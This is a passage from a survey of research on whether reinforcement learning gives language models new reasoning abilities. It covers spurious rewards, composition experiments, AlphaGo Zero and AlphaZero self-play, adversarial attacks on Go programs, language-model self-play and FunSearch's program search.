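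Talwar and colleagues found that practical samplers do not reach the power distribution. They mostly keep the candidates to which the base model assigns the highest probability, and a simple procedure that periodically copies the most probable partial answers recreated most of the gains. These results undermine the theory behind power sampling more than they undermine the elicitation reading, which only requires that a base model's more probable answers tend to be its better ones.

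*What RL Brings to Reasoning* poses a more serious challenge. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised the first-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%, while power sampling did no better than always taking the most probable token. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of RL's gain for two Qwen3 models and a Llama model. The results disagree partly because the baseline in this study already used a fairly low temperature. But when Karan and Du's results are measured from their low-temperature scores, power sampling still closes 61% and 70% of the gap for their two Qwen models. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from differences in models and training.

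The same study then let the base model write its own answers but substituted the RL model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of RL's gain on the AIME problems. Making the base model begin its answers with "Alright", as the RL model did, recovered 35% of the gain. The later substitutions contributed more, and using the base model's own first choice at those points did not work nearly as well.

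So RL had exaggerated the base model's preferences and, at a small number of points, reversed them. Even so, with 256 attempts the RL model solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model 61.6%. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the RL model alone. Some of what the model learned from RL may therefore be useful on problems that the RL model misses because its answers have become too similar.

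### Rewards that ignore the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only incorrect answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Even rewarding the model for putting its final answer in a box, whether or not the answer was correct, raised accuracy by 13.8 points.

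Shao and colleagues found that part of the explanation was the model's habit of writing Python code as it reasoned. Before this training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training made the habit much more common, whichever reward they used.

Oddly, random rewards can strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% gets no further push upward after reaching 1.2%, but a token at 90% can rise freely because its ceiling would be 108%.

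Spurious rewards often helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but they mostly left Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models about the same or made them worse. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did clearly better with correct rewards than with the other rewards, which changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which used newly generated calculation problems instead, only correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model.

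The review treats the question as open, because some researchers find the clipping effect too small to matter and report gains in other model families. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompt matters too. It trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem.

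If Qwen had memorized much of the benchmark, its gains from spurious rewards involve memorized answers and reveal little about reasoning. If clipping is responsible, the gains show that RL can strengthen a useful habit without any information about which answers are right. Under either explanation, correct rewards could still teach the model something, and they did better than spurious ones on both sets of fresh problems.

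### Lucky guesses and a fairer test

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if the final answer is right, even when the reasoning is wrong. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone making 1,024 random guesses per problem would "solve" about 64% of the problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that for tasks like this, results at large k partly measure luck. Bad reasoning behind right answers is also common at small k. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude to judge 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with correct answers.

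Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked the successful solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On a grade-school benchmark, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On a filtered set of AIME problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the RL model for 4 of 6. Guessing is also a poor explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass every test. Guessing probably does not explain the whole pattern, though the hand-checked samples are small.

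*Beyond Pass@k* proposes counting only the problems on which at least a given share of a model's answers are correct. This filters out most guessing, but it also filters out the rare successes at issue unless the required share is very small. It is better to keep pass@k and use tasks, such as formal proofs, where the verifier checks the entire solution.

The apparent gain from RL also depends on the baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat a base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since these require no training. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave their base models no examples. They measured 34.5% first-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, while Karan and Du measured 49.8% for the same model. Both groups reported about 74% after RL, so the apparent gain was about 40 percentage points for Yue and colleagues and 24 for Karan and Du.

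A fair test of new ability would give the base model a good prompt and enough tokens to finish its reasoning. It would use problems newer than the training data, include several model families, and sample the base model twice to measure how much the set of solved problems changes by chance. Most of the evidence so far comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family, so it may not apply to the far larger systems behind the mathematical results of 2026.

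Even with a good test, it is hard to show that the base model could not solve a problem at all. After 8,192 failures in a row, researchers can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about one in 2,700. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million straight failures. It may be more practical to build tasks around a skill that the base model is known to lack.

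## How reinforcement learning can build skills the starting model lacked

Several research groups have tested whether RL can teach a model a skill it lacks at the start. They invent a small system of rules, teach the model the parts, and then train it with RL. The model often gains the new skill, but rarely unless it already solves some of the training problems by chance.

### How small gains compound

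If a model gets each step of a twenty-step task right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. Less than doubling the success rate on each step makes the model about 376,000 times more likely to finish the task.

This improvement can be described as sharpening or as a new skill. At each step, RL made answers that were already likely more likely. As a result, the model now solves about a third of the time a problem it almost never solved before, which counts as a new ability if the number of attempts is limited. Sharpening explains how the model improved, but the success rate on whole tasks is a better guide to what people can now use it for.

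RL could hardly teach the model a missing skill by training on the whole task, because almost no group of attempts would contain a success to reward. Training on single steps of the task would provide a useful signal in nearly every group.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four invented systems of symbols. In one, inspired by the Enigma cipher machine, the model adds two three-letter sequences position by position, with A counting as zero and the alphabet wrapping around after Z. For example, A, C, Z plus B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 problems with one operation each, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

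Of the test problems that a starting model never solved in 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training. The problems that reached this threshold had an average success rate of about 60%. Accuracy on whole problems closely followed the product of the accuracies on their steps, as expected if errors compound across steps. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had mastered before training.

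Failing 128 times is weak evidence that a model lacked an ability. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. It would have a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The starting models could probably have solved some of the newly solved problems if given as many attempts as Yue and colleagues allowed.

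### Combining skills in new ways

Compounding explains the gain only if the model already knows how to combine the steps. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a model that mostly lacked this skill. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text, for example by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to apply single functions from their names alone. Then they trained it with RL on problems that nested two functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and rewarded only a correct final string. They tested the model on functions that had not appeared in the RL stage.

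RL on pairs raised accuracy on nests of three functions from about 5% to 30%, and on nests of four from 1% to 15%. RL on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but the model still solved fewer than 25% of the pairs and almost none of the triples. If its only errors had been in applying individual functions, it would have solved about 81% of the pairs and 73% of the triples. But it usually ignored or misread the nesting. After RL on pairs, it never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

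The training method also mattered. Yuan and colleagues tried rejection fine-tuning, which keeps a model's correct answers and trains the model to imitate them. Trained this way on the same pairs, the model solved 15% of new pairs and at most 2.6% of triples, compared with 64% and 27% for RL.

On problems that nested five functions, the RL model's lead over its starting model grew from about 4 percentage points on the first attempt to about 25 after roughly a thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on standard benchmarks, where the lead shrank with more attempts. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the lead also shrank on single functions and pairs. They suspect that standard benchmarks consist largely of problems that base models can already solve with enough attempts, which leaves RL little to add.

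The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number problems before RL on the string functions and 35% afterward, with no RL on Countdown. A model that had not learned the basics failed completely.

It is less clear that the skill was new to Llama. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, object that a large pretrained model may already have patterns of composition that RL can amplify. Llama had surely seen nested function calls in code. The first stage of the experiment then trained it on about 116,000 examples with one function each, which may have taught it to apply one function and stop. If so, RL partly restored what Llama had learned in pretraining.

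Other experiments give conflicting results on how much a model must learn about combining skills before RL. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills rarely helped models solve problems that combined them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in the training. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on combined problems also failed when the model had the separate skills but had seen no examples of combining them beforehand. After the model was fine-tuned on two-part examples, RL extended the skill to problems with three to five parts.

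Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a likely explanation, which is that RL works if the model produces at least a few complete solutions during training. The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem required two to four operations, including both kinds. Three small models received different supervised training and then identical RL. Their first-attempt accuracy before and after RL, in percent, was:

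| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| One operation, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations, separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

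All three models that learned the operations separately could perform each one almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned to combine them through RL. Qu found that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once when given 64 attempts at each. Those few successes were apparently enough for RL to begin improving the model.

Before RL, the models in the second row almost always failed when asked to perform the second operation by itself, but they sometimes used it correctly within a complete solution. Testing component skills separately can therefore miss a skill that a model can use only within a complete solution. This complicates the idea that a model must have the component skills before RL.

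*Composition-RL* (2026) tested combined problems on larger models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It joined existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs instead of the original problems raised accuracy on sets of three joined problems from 40% to 69% for the smallest model and from 58% to 78% for the largest. The benefit therefore persists at 30 billion parameters, but these accuracies are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show that the larger models solved problems previously out of reach.

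### Shortcuts that pretraining did not contain

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model from scratch on an invented grammar so that they would know exactly what it had seen. In this grammar, each letter can expand into certain strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. The pretraining text consisted of chains of single expansions and contractions. In the RL stage, the model had to reduce a long word to one letter, using at most 256 tokens. On harder problems, making one contraction at a time would exceed this limit.

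During reinforcement learning, the model learned to skip steps. If ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, then bae can contract directly to a. The pretraining text contained no such shortcuts. Of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none in 1,024 attempts each, while the RL model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts.

Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then leveled off. It also found shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules of the grammar and reached the right letter anyway. GRPO discourages these because it compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and some feature, such as a particular shortcut, appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain it shows that the push toward the feature is proportional to

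k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and three failures, GRPO makes the shortcut less likely, because its share of the successes minus its share of the failures is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the successes, including the one that uses the shortcut.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-4B, in which the model had to simplify logic circuits within a length limit. They first taught it to remove one component at a time. At the four levels where that method exceeded the limit, the model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 attempts, and every one of these solutions used a valid shortcut. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a related kind of shortcut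 that training had never required.

The length limit makes this result less impressive, because the starting model might have solved many of the same problems if it had been allowed to write more. RL created a shorter method for problems that a longer one could in principle solve. A shorter method can still matter a great deal in mathematics, where people turn long derivations into lemmas and then use each lemma as a single step.

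### What pretraining has to supply

In the same grammar, Abdulsalam and colleagues varied the pretraining text. The model developed shortcuts earlier and more strongly during RL when that text contained runs of consecutive contractions. Far fewer shortcuts emerged when the text contained about as many contractions but fewer of them in a row. The model needed to have seen contractions in sequence as well as individual contractions.

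Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled every stage of training for small models with 100 million parameters. They pretrained the models on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used RL on problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct, which ruled out lucky guesses.

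On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised first-attempt accuracy but did not improve pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model sometimes solved within 128 attempts, did improve pass@128, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on much easier or much harder problems worked less well.

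They also varied how much the model had seen of a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. In one setting, pretraining included problems with up to 20 operations. In the second, any problems included had only two operations. When these two-operation problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL could not transfer the longer reasoning to the second setting. When they made up 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations.

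It is unclear how the 1% figure applies to a frontier model. In these experiments, 1% was at most about 100 million tokens. Few specialized subjects would make up 1% of a modern training set, but many would have 100 million tokens, so the answer depends on whether the share of the data or the number of examples matters.

Zhang and colleagues also studied mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a narrower set of data before RL begins. They used problems with 11 to 14 operations for both stages and kept total computation fixed. Combining mid-training with RL beat RL alone by 10.8 percentage points on the hardest problems. Results on those problems were best when a modest share of the computation went to mid-training and most of it went to RL.

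### Getting a first correct answer

When a model never solves a problem, developers can help it produce a first success. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put worked examples in half the prompts at the start of RL and gradually reduced that share to zero. They tested the method on Q, a terse programming language used in finance, with a 7-billion-parameter model that had some pretraining on Q but solved none of the test problems.

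Showing this model worked examples without RL raised its success rate to only 0.4%. Ordinary RL raised it to 5.0%, and RL with the temporary examples raised it to 26.3%. Ordinary RL mostly taught the model to write valid Q, increasing the share of its answers that were valid from 3% to 89%. The reward also gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, so the model could improve before it solved a whole problem.

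*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses a stronger model as a teacher. Each of three rounds begins by sampling 256 answers per training problem from the model being trained, to find problems it rarely or never solves. The teacher writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and the model trains on those solutions, then undergoes RL on a suitable range of problems. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on competition problems rose by 9.8 percentage points with this method and fell by 0.5 with ordinary RL.

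Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a starting model had not solved a problem within 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve the problem in 226 of them. In about 38 other cases, the trained model could no longer solve a problem that the starting model had solved. These counts are approximate, since some do not match the percentages reported for the same models.

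The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the long reasoning of its R1 model, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. A tight limit on answer length or an unsuitable prompt could explain this, and some of the improvement might then come from learning to finish within the limit. The experiment also lacked a comparison with a model trained only on the teacher's solutions. It therefore supports combining teaching with RL, but provides little evidence of what RL contributed.

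### Longer training

Nvidia's ProRL (2025) is the best-known argument for training longer. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues' summary, prolonged RL can let a model solve some problems that its base model did not solve even with extensive sampling. However, Wu and colleagues found that a later ProRL model had lost more solvable problems than it had gained. Both findings can be true because a model can learn to solve some hard problems while losing rare solutions to others.

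The invented grammar shows how a short experiment could miss a new skill. For roughly the first 5,000 training iterations, the model mainly got better at single contractions. Shortcuts then began to spread, but they didn't outnumber single contractions until about iteration 12,500. Someone who stopped early would have concluded that RL only sharpened skills the model already had. By comparison, Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps and Qu for 150, although step counts for such different models are not directly comparable.

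More training does not always help, since the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues lowered pass@256 on ordinary competition problems. It probably helps most when the training problems require something the model has not yet learned and the model solves them often enough to learn it.

### From invented tasks to frontier models

The best-supported condition for RL to extend a model's abilities is that the model sometimes succeeds during training. The other conditions that recur in these experiments mostly make such successes more likely. A model that already has the component skills can try combining them. Problems that get harder in steps, such as pairs of functions before triples, keep the next level within reach. More attempts per problem, or temporary hints, make the model more likely to find a solution. The evidence that long training is also necessary is weaker.

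Frontier models probably meet these conditions more easily than the small models in the experiments, because they have learned far more facts and techniques and their developers can run many more attempts. RL therefore plausibly gave the models behind the mathematics of 2026 some skills that pretraining had not. But it is much harder to show that these models lacked a skill before RL, because nobody can list everything they learned from the web.

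The invented tasks also have exact rules and known parts, and a developer can make a problem slightly harder by adding another operation. Research problems seldom come with a series of gradually harder versions. A developer can train a model on easier theorems, but may not know which ones would prepare it for a particular conjecture, or whether the missing idea is a combination of known techniques. Games avoid part of this difficulty because a player that trains against itself faces a stronger opponent whenever it improves.

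## Learning from self-play with no human examples

In 2017 DeepMind trained a program called AlphaGo Zero to play Go without showing it any human games. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves against itself. Three days later it won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its successor, AlphaZero, reached a superhuman level in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in the same way. These programs' knowledge of good play must have come from the rules and the computation used to apply them, so they are the clearest case of superhuman skill learned without human examples.

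### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and a value, v, which estimates whether the player to move will win. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

The program chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a sequence of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move on the path. At each step, the simulation takes the move a with the highest value of

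Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of earlier simulations that went through move a, P(a) is the network's probability for that move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves in the position. The constant c controls how much the search explores. The first term favors moves that have worked well so far, and the second favors moves the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried.

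Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations, 90 through move A and 10 through move B. Move A has a network probability of 60% and an average value of 0.20, so it scores 0.20 + 0.6 × 10/91, or about 0.27. Move B has a probability of 10% but an average value of 0.25, so it scores about 0.34, and the search tries it next. An untried move with a probability of 1% scores 0.10. That score rises as the search tries other moves and would reach 0.32 by the thousandth simulation, so the search would eventually try this move too.

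After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program picks a move according to how often it tried each one. Both sides play this way until the game ends and the rules decide the winner. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. In the second term, π(a) is the search's probability of choosing move a, and p(a) is the network's. If the network gave a move 5% and the search gave it 60%, training pushes the network's probability toward 60%. The last term, scaled by λ, keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorizing particular games. The updated network makes the next searches stronger, and those searches give the network better targets.

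Self-play rarely leaves the network without a training signal, whereas a language model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. Even a game between two random players has a winner, and the search provides a target for every move. The search can also correct the network, because it applies the rules several moves ahead and may show that the network's top-rated move loses.

### Training time and match scores

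AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days and overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. DeepMind then trained a larger version for 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report the results for AlphaZero. They trained a separate network for each game with almost the same settings, then played matches of 100 games at one minute per move:

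| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times are short because 5,000 specialized chips generated the games in parallel. In chess, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero must have made far better choices about which positions to examine. Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero also benefits from averaging the network's evaluations over many positions, because individual errors tend to cancel out. Conventional chess search looks for the single best line and can carry the largest error through to the final decision.

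### What human games gave the original AlphaGo

Programmers had long built chess knowledge into their programs by hand, but nobody found rules of thumb that worked well for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, recounts that programs therefore had to learn Go from databases of games and later from self-play. The original AlphaGo learned from both. DeepMind first trained a network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it with RL, and trained a second network to predict the winners of the first network's self-play games.

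To measure what imitation contributes, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games alone. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in held-out games from the same online server as its training games. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, and it remained better at predicting human moves and the results of professional games, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Human games gave the network a quick start and a good model of how people play, but self-play produced a stronger player.

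This comparison shows the disadvantage of stopping at imitation. AlphaGo Master is better evidence about starting with human games and then improving through self-play, because it used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. In DeepMind's internal tournament, Master had an Elo rating of 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero had 5,185. With a 327-point gap, the stronger player should win about 87% of games, which is close to the actual result of their match. However, Master also used hand-designed features, so the human games may not explain the gap.

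In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) say the newer program is strong because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The evidence shows that human games were unnecessary, but it only weakly suggests that they were harmful. Master was already far better than any person. Even AlphaGo Lee went beyond its human examples in the second game against Lee Sedol, when move 37 surprised the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make that move.

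### What the programs learned

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, as beginners do, and after 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later preferred variations that nobody had known. People learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences, among their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training.

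The same happened in chess, where AlphaZero independently found the 12 most popular human openings. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of the network's representations corresponded closely to human chess concepts, and that none of these were present before training. Some human concepts therefore seem to reflect the games themselves, since a program that had never seen a person play also learned them.

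Training stored a great deal of knowledge in the network's weights, but the programs' superhuman play depended on search at every move. When AlphaGo Zero played its network's most probable move without searching, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, its rating was 5,185.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

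In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess knowledge that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They compared continuations that AlphaZero's search chose with ones it rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a simple direction in the network's internal activity that distinguished the two, and treated it as a candidate concept.

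The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts for teachability and novelty. A concept counted as teachable if training another program on examples of it made that program improve faster on similar positions. To judge novelty, they compared the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on positions from grandmasters' games, and kept concepts that contained information found only in the activity from AlphaZero's games.

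In one chess position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue attacking a weakened king. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The retreat eased the pressure on the king and gave the opponent time to respond, but it was the only plan that kept the advantage.

Four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, solved puzzles based on such concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%, according to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

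The result is encouraging because the grandmasters learned from examples, without anyone putting the concepts into words. But judging from these percentages, the tests seem to have had only 12 to 16 puzzles, in which case the smallest gain was a single puzzle. Practice with AlphaZero's style in general could also explain some of the improvement. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would choose, which is a reasonable standard only because AlphaZero's strength is so well established.

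### How human Go changed

*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, said "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong" after losing to AlphaGo Master in 2017. Professionals soon had similar programs to study with. *Computers and chess masters* summarizes research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' decisions had been fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain leveled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

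Other changes in the same years could have caused this, but a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues makes that less likely. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers did. In a separate study, Shin and colleagues found that more novel play was associated with better decisions after the programs arrived. This is some evidence that players did more than memorize the programs' most common moves.

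The change looks smaller over a longer period. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyzed 118,348 human games played between 1600 and 2024 and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves. But the analysis measures openings by their first two moves, so it could miss changes in the corner sequences that follow, where AlphaGo Zero found new variations. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example so far of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems.

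### Amateur tricks that beat superhuman programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that also learned through self-play. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they did not play Go well. They won by getting KataGo to make serious blunders. In the best-known attack, the attacker gradually surrounds a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, and KataGo does not defend the group until it is too late to save it.

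The trick also worked, without further training, against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. Training KataGo to defend against it did not remove the weakness.

KataGo had learned to play extremely well in positions that arise between strong players, but self-play probably produced too few of the strange positions that the attackers aimed for. A perfect Go player would have no such weakness, because no trick can beat correct play. An Elo rating measures average results against particular opponents, so a highly rated program can still make a mistake that any informed amateur could exploit.

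This is somewhat encouraging for human supervisors, because people could understand and reproduce a flaw in a system that played far better than they did. But they needed another trained program to find the flaw.

### What games provide

Unlike most subjects, Go, chess and shogi have complete rules that could be given to the programs, so a search could work out exactly what position any sequence of moves would produce. Practice in these games also required only computation. If AlphaGo Zero's games averaged 200 moves, the time spent choosing moves in its first three days of training added up to about 12 years.

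Games also end with a clear result, although Go's rules needed adjusting. Under the usual human rules, the score is not well defined if play stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero under a version of the rules that a computer can always score. Many domains have no score that a computer can always calculate. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games where one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see the whole position.

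### Self-play for language models

Researchers have tried to recreate this loop for language models by having one model write problems and then solve them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) does this with programming. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to check that it works and record the output. The model then practices on tasks such as predicting the output or reconstructing the program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

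The "zero" in the title is narrower than the one in AlphaGo Zero, because the algorithm starts with a pretrained base model. It needs one because a language model with random weights would almost never write a program that runs, whereas random moves produce a complete game of Go. Pretraining supplies the first successes, so these experiments cannot show that human examples were unnecessary.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies the idea to optimization problems such as scheduling or allocating resources. In one role, the model writes a description of a problem in ordinary language, along with a mathematical formulation and code that calls a conventional solver. In the other, it sees only the description and has to reconstruct the formulation and code. Both roles use the same weights, so practice at writing valid problems can also make the model better at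 solving them.

A model that writes problems can make them harder by making them invalid or pointless, whereas an opponent in Go can make the game harder only by playing well. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven combinations of rewards and checks on two tasks in which the model predicts a program's output. When the researchers removed the check that runs each proposed program before it enters the training data, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward tested. If the solver's reward did not use true answers, basing the problem writer's reward on them made the collapse faster.

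Problems can also be valid without being useful. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, note that earlier methods stopped improving even when they had plenty of computation. They gave the model a third role, rating each new problem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to the target problems the solver still cannot do. On Lean proofs, this method took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level at which their best ordinary RL method was expected to stop improving. After 200 rounds of training, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the target problems than one with 671 billion. However, the larger model had only four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one had trained on problems chosen to help it solve those targets.

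## Search guided by automatic scoring

For some mathematical problems, nobody knows the best solution, but a short program can score any proposed solution, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve use such programs to guide a language model. The model proposes changes to a piece of code, a scoring program tests each new version, and the system shows the best versions to the model again. This method has broken human records in mathematics without changing the model's weights.

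### How FunSearch works

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are defined on a grid whose points have n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three on a line, where lines can wrap around the edges of the grid. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has 4 of the grid's 9 points. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, and nobody knows the size of its largest cap set.

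In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The language model only had to write the function that sets the priorities. The first version of this function gave every point the same priority.

In each round, the system picks two stored versions of this function, favoring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score. The model continues the series by writing a third version. An evaluator runs the new version and counts the points in the resulting set. If the run finishes in time and the set is a valid cap set, the system stores the new version with its score.

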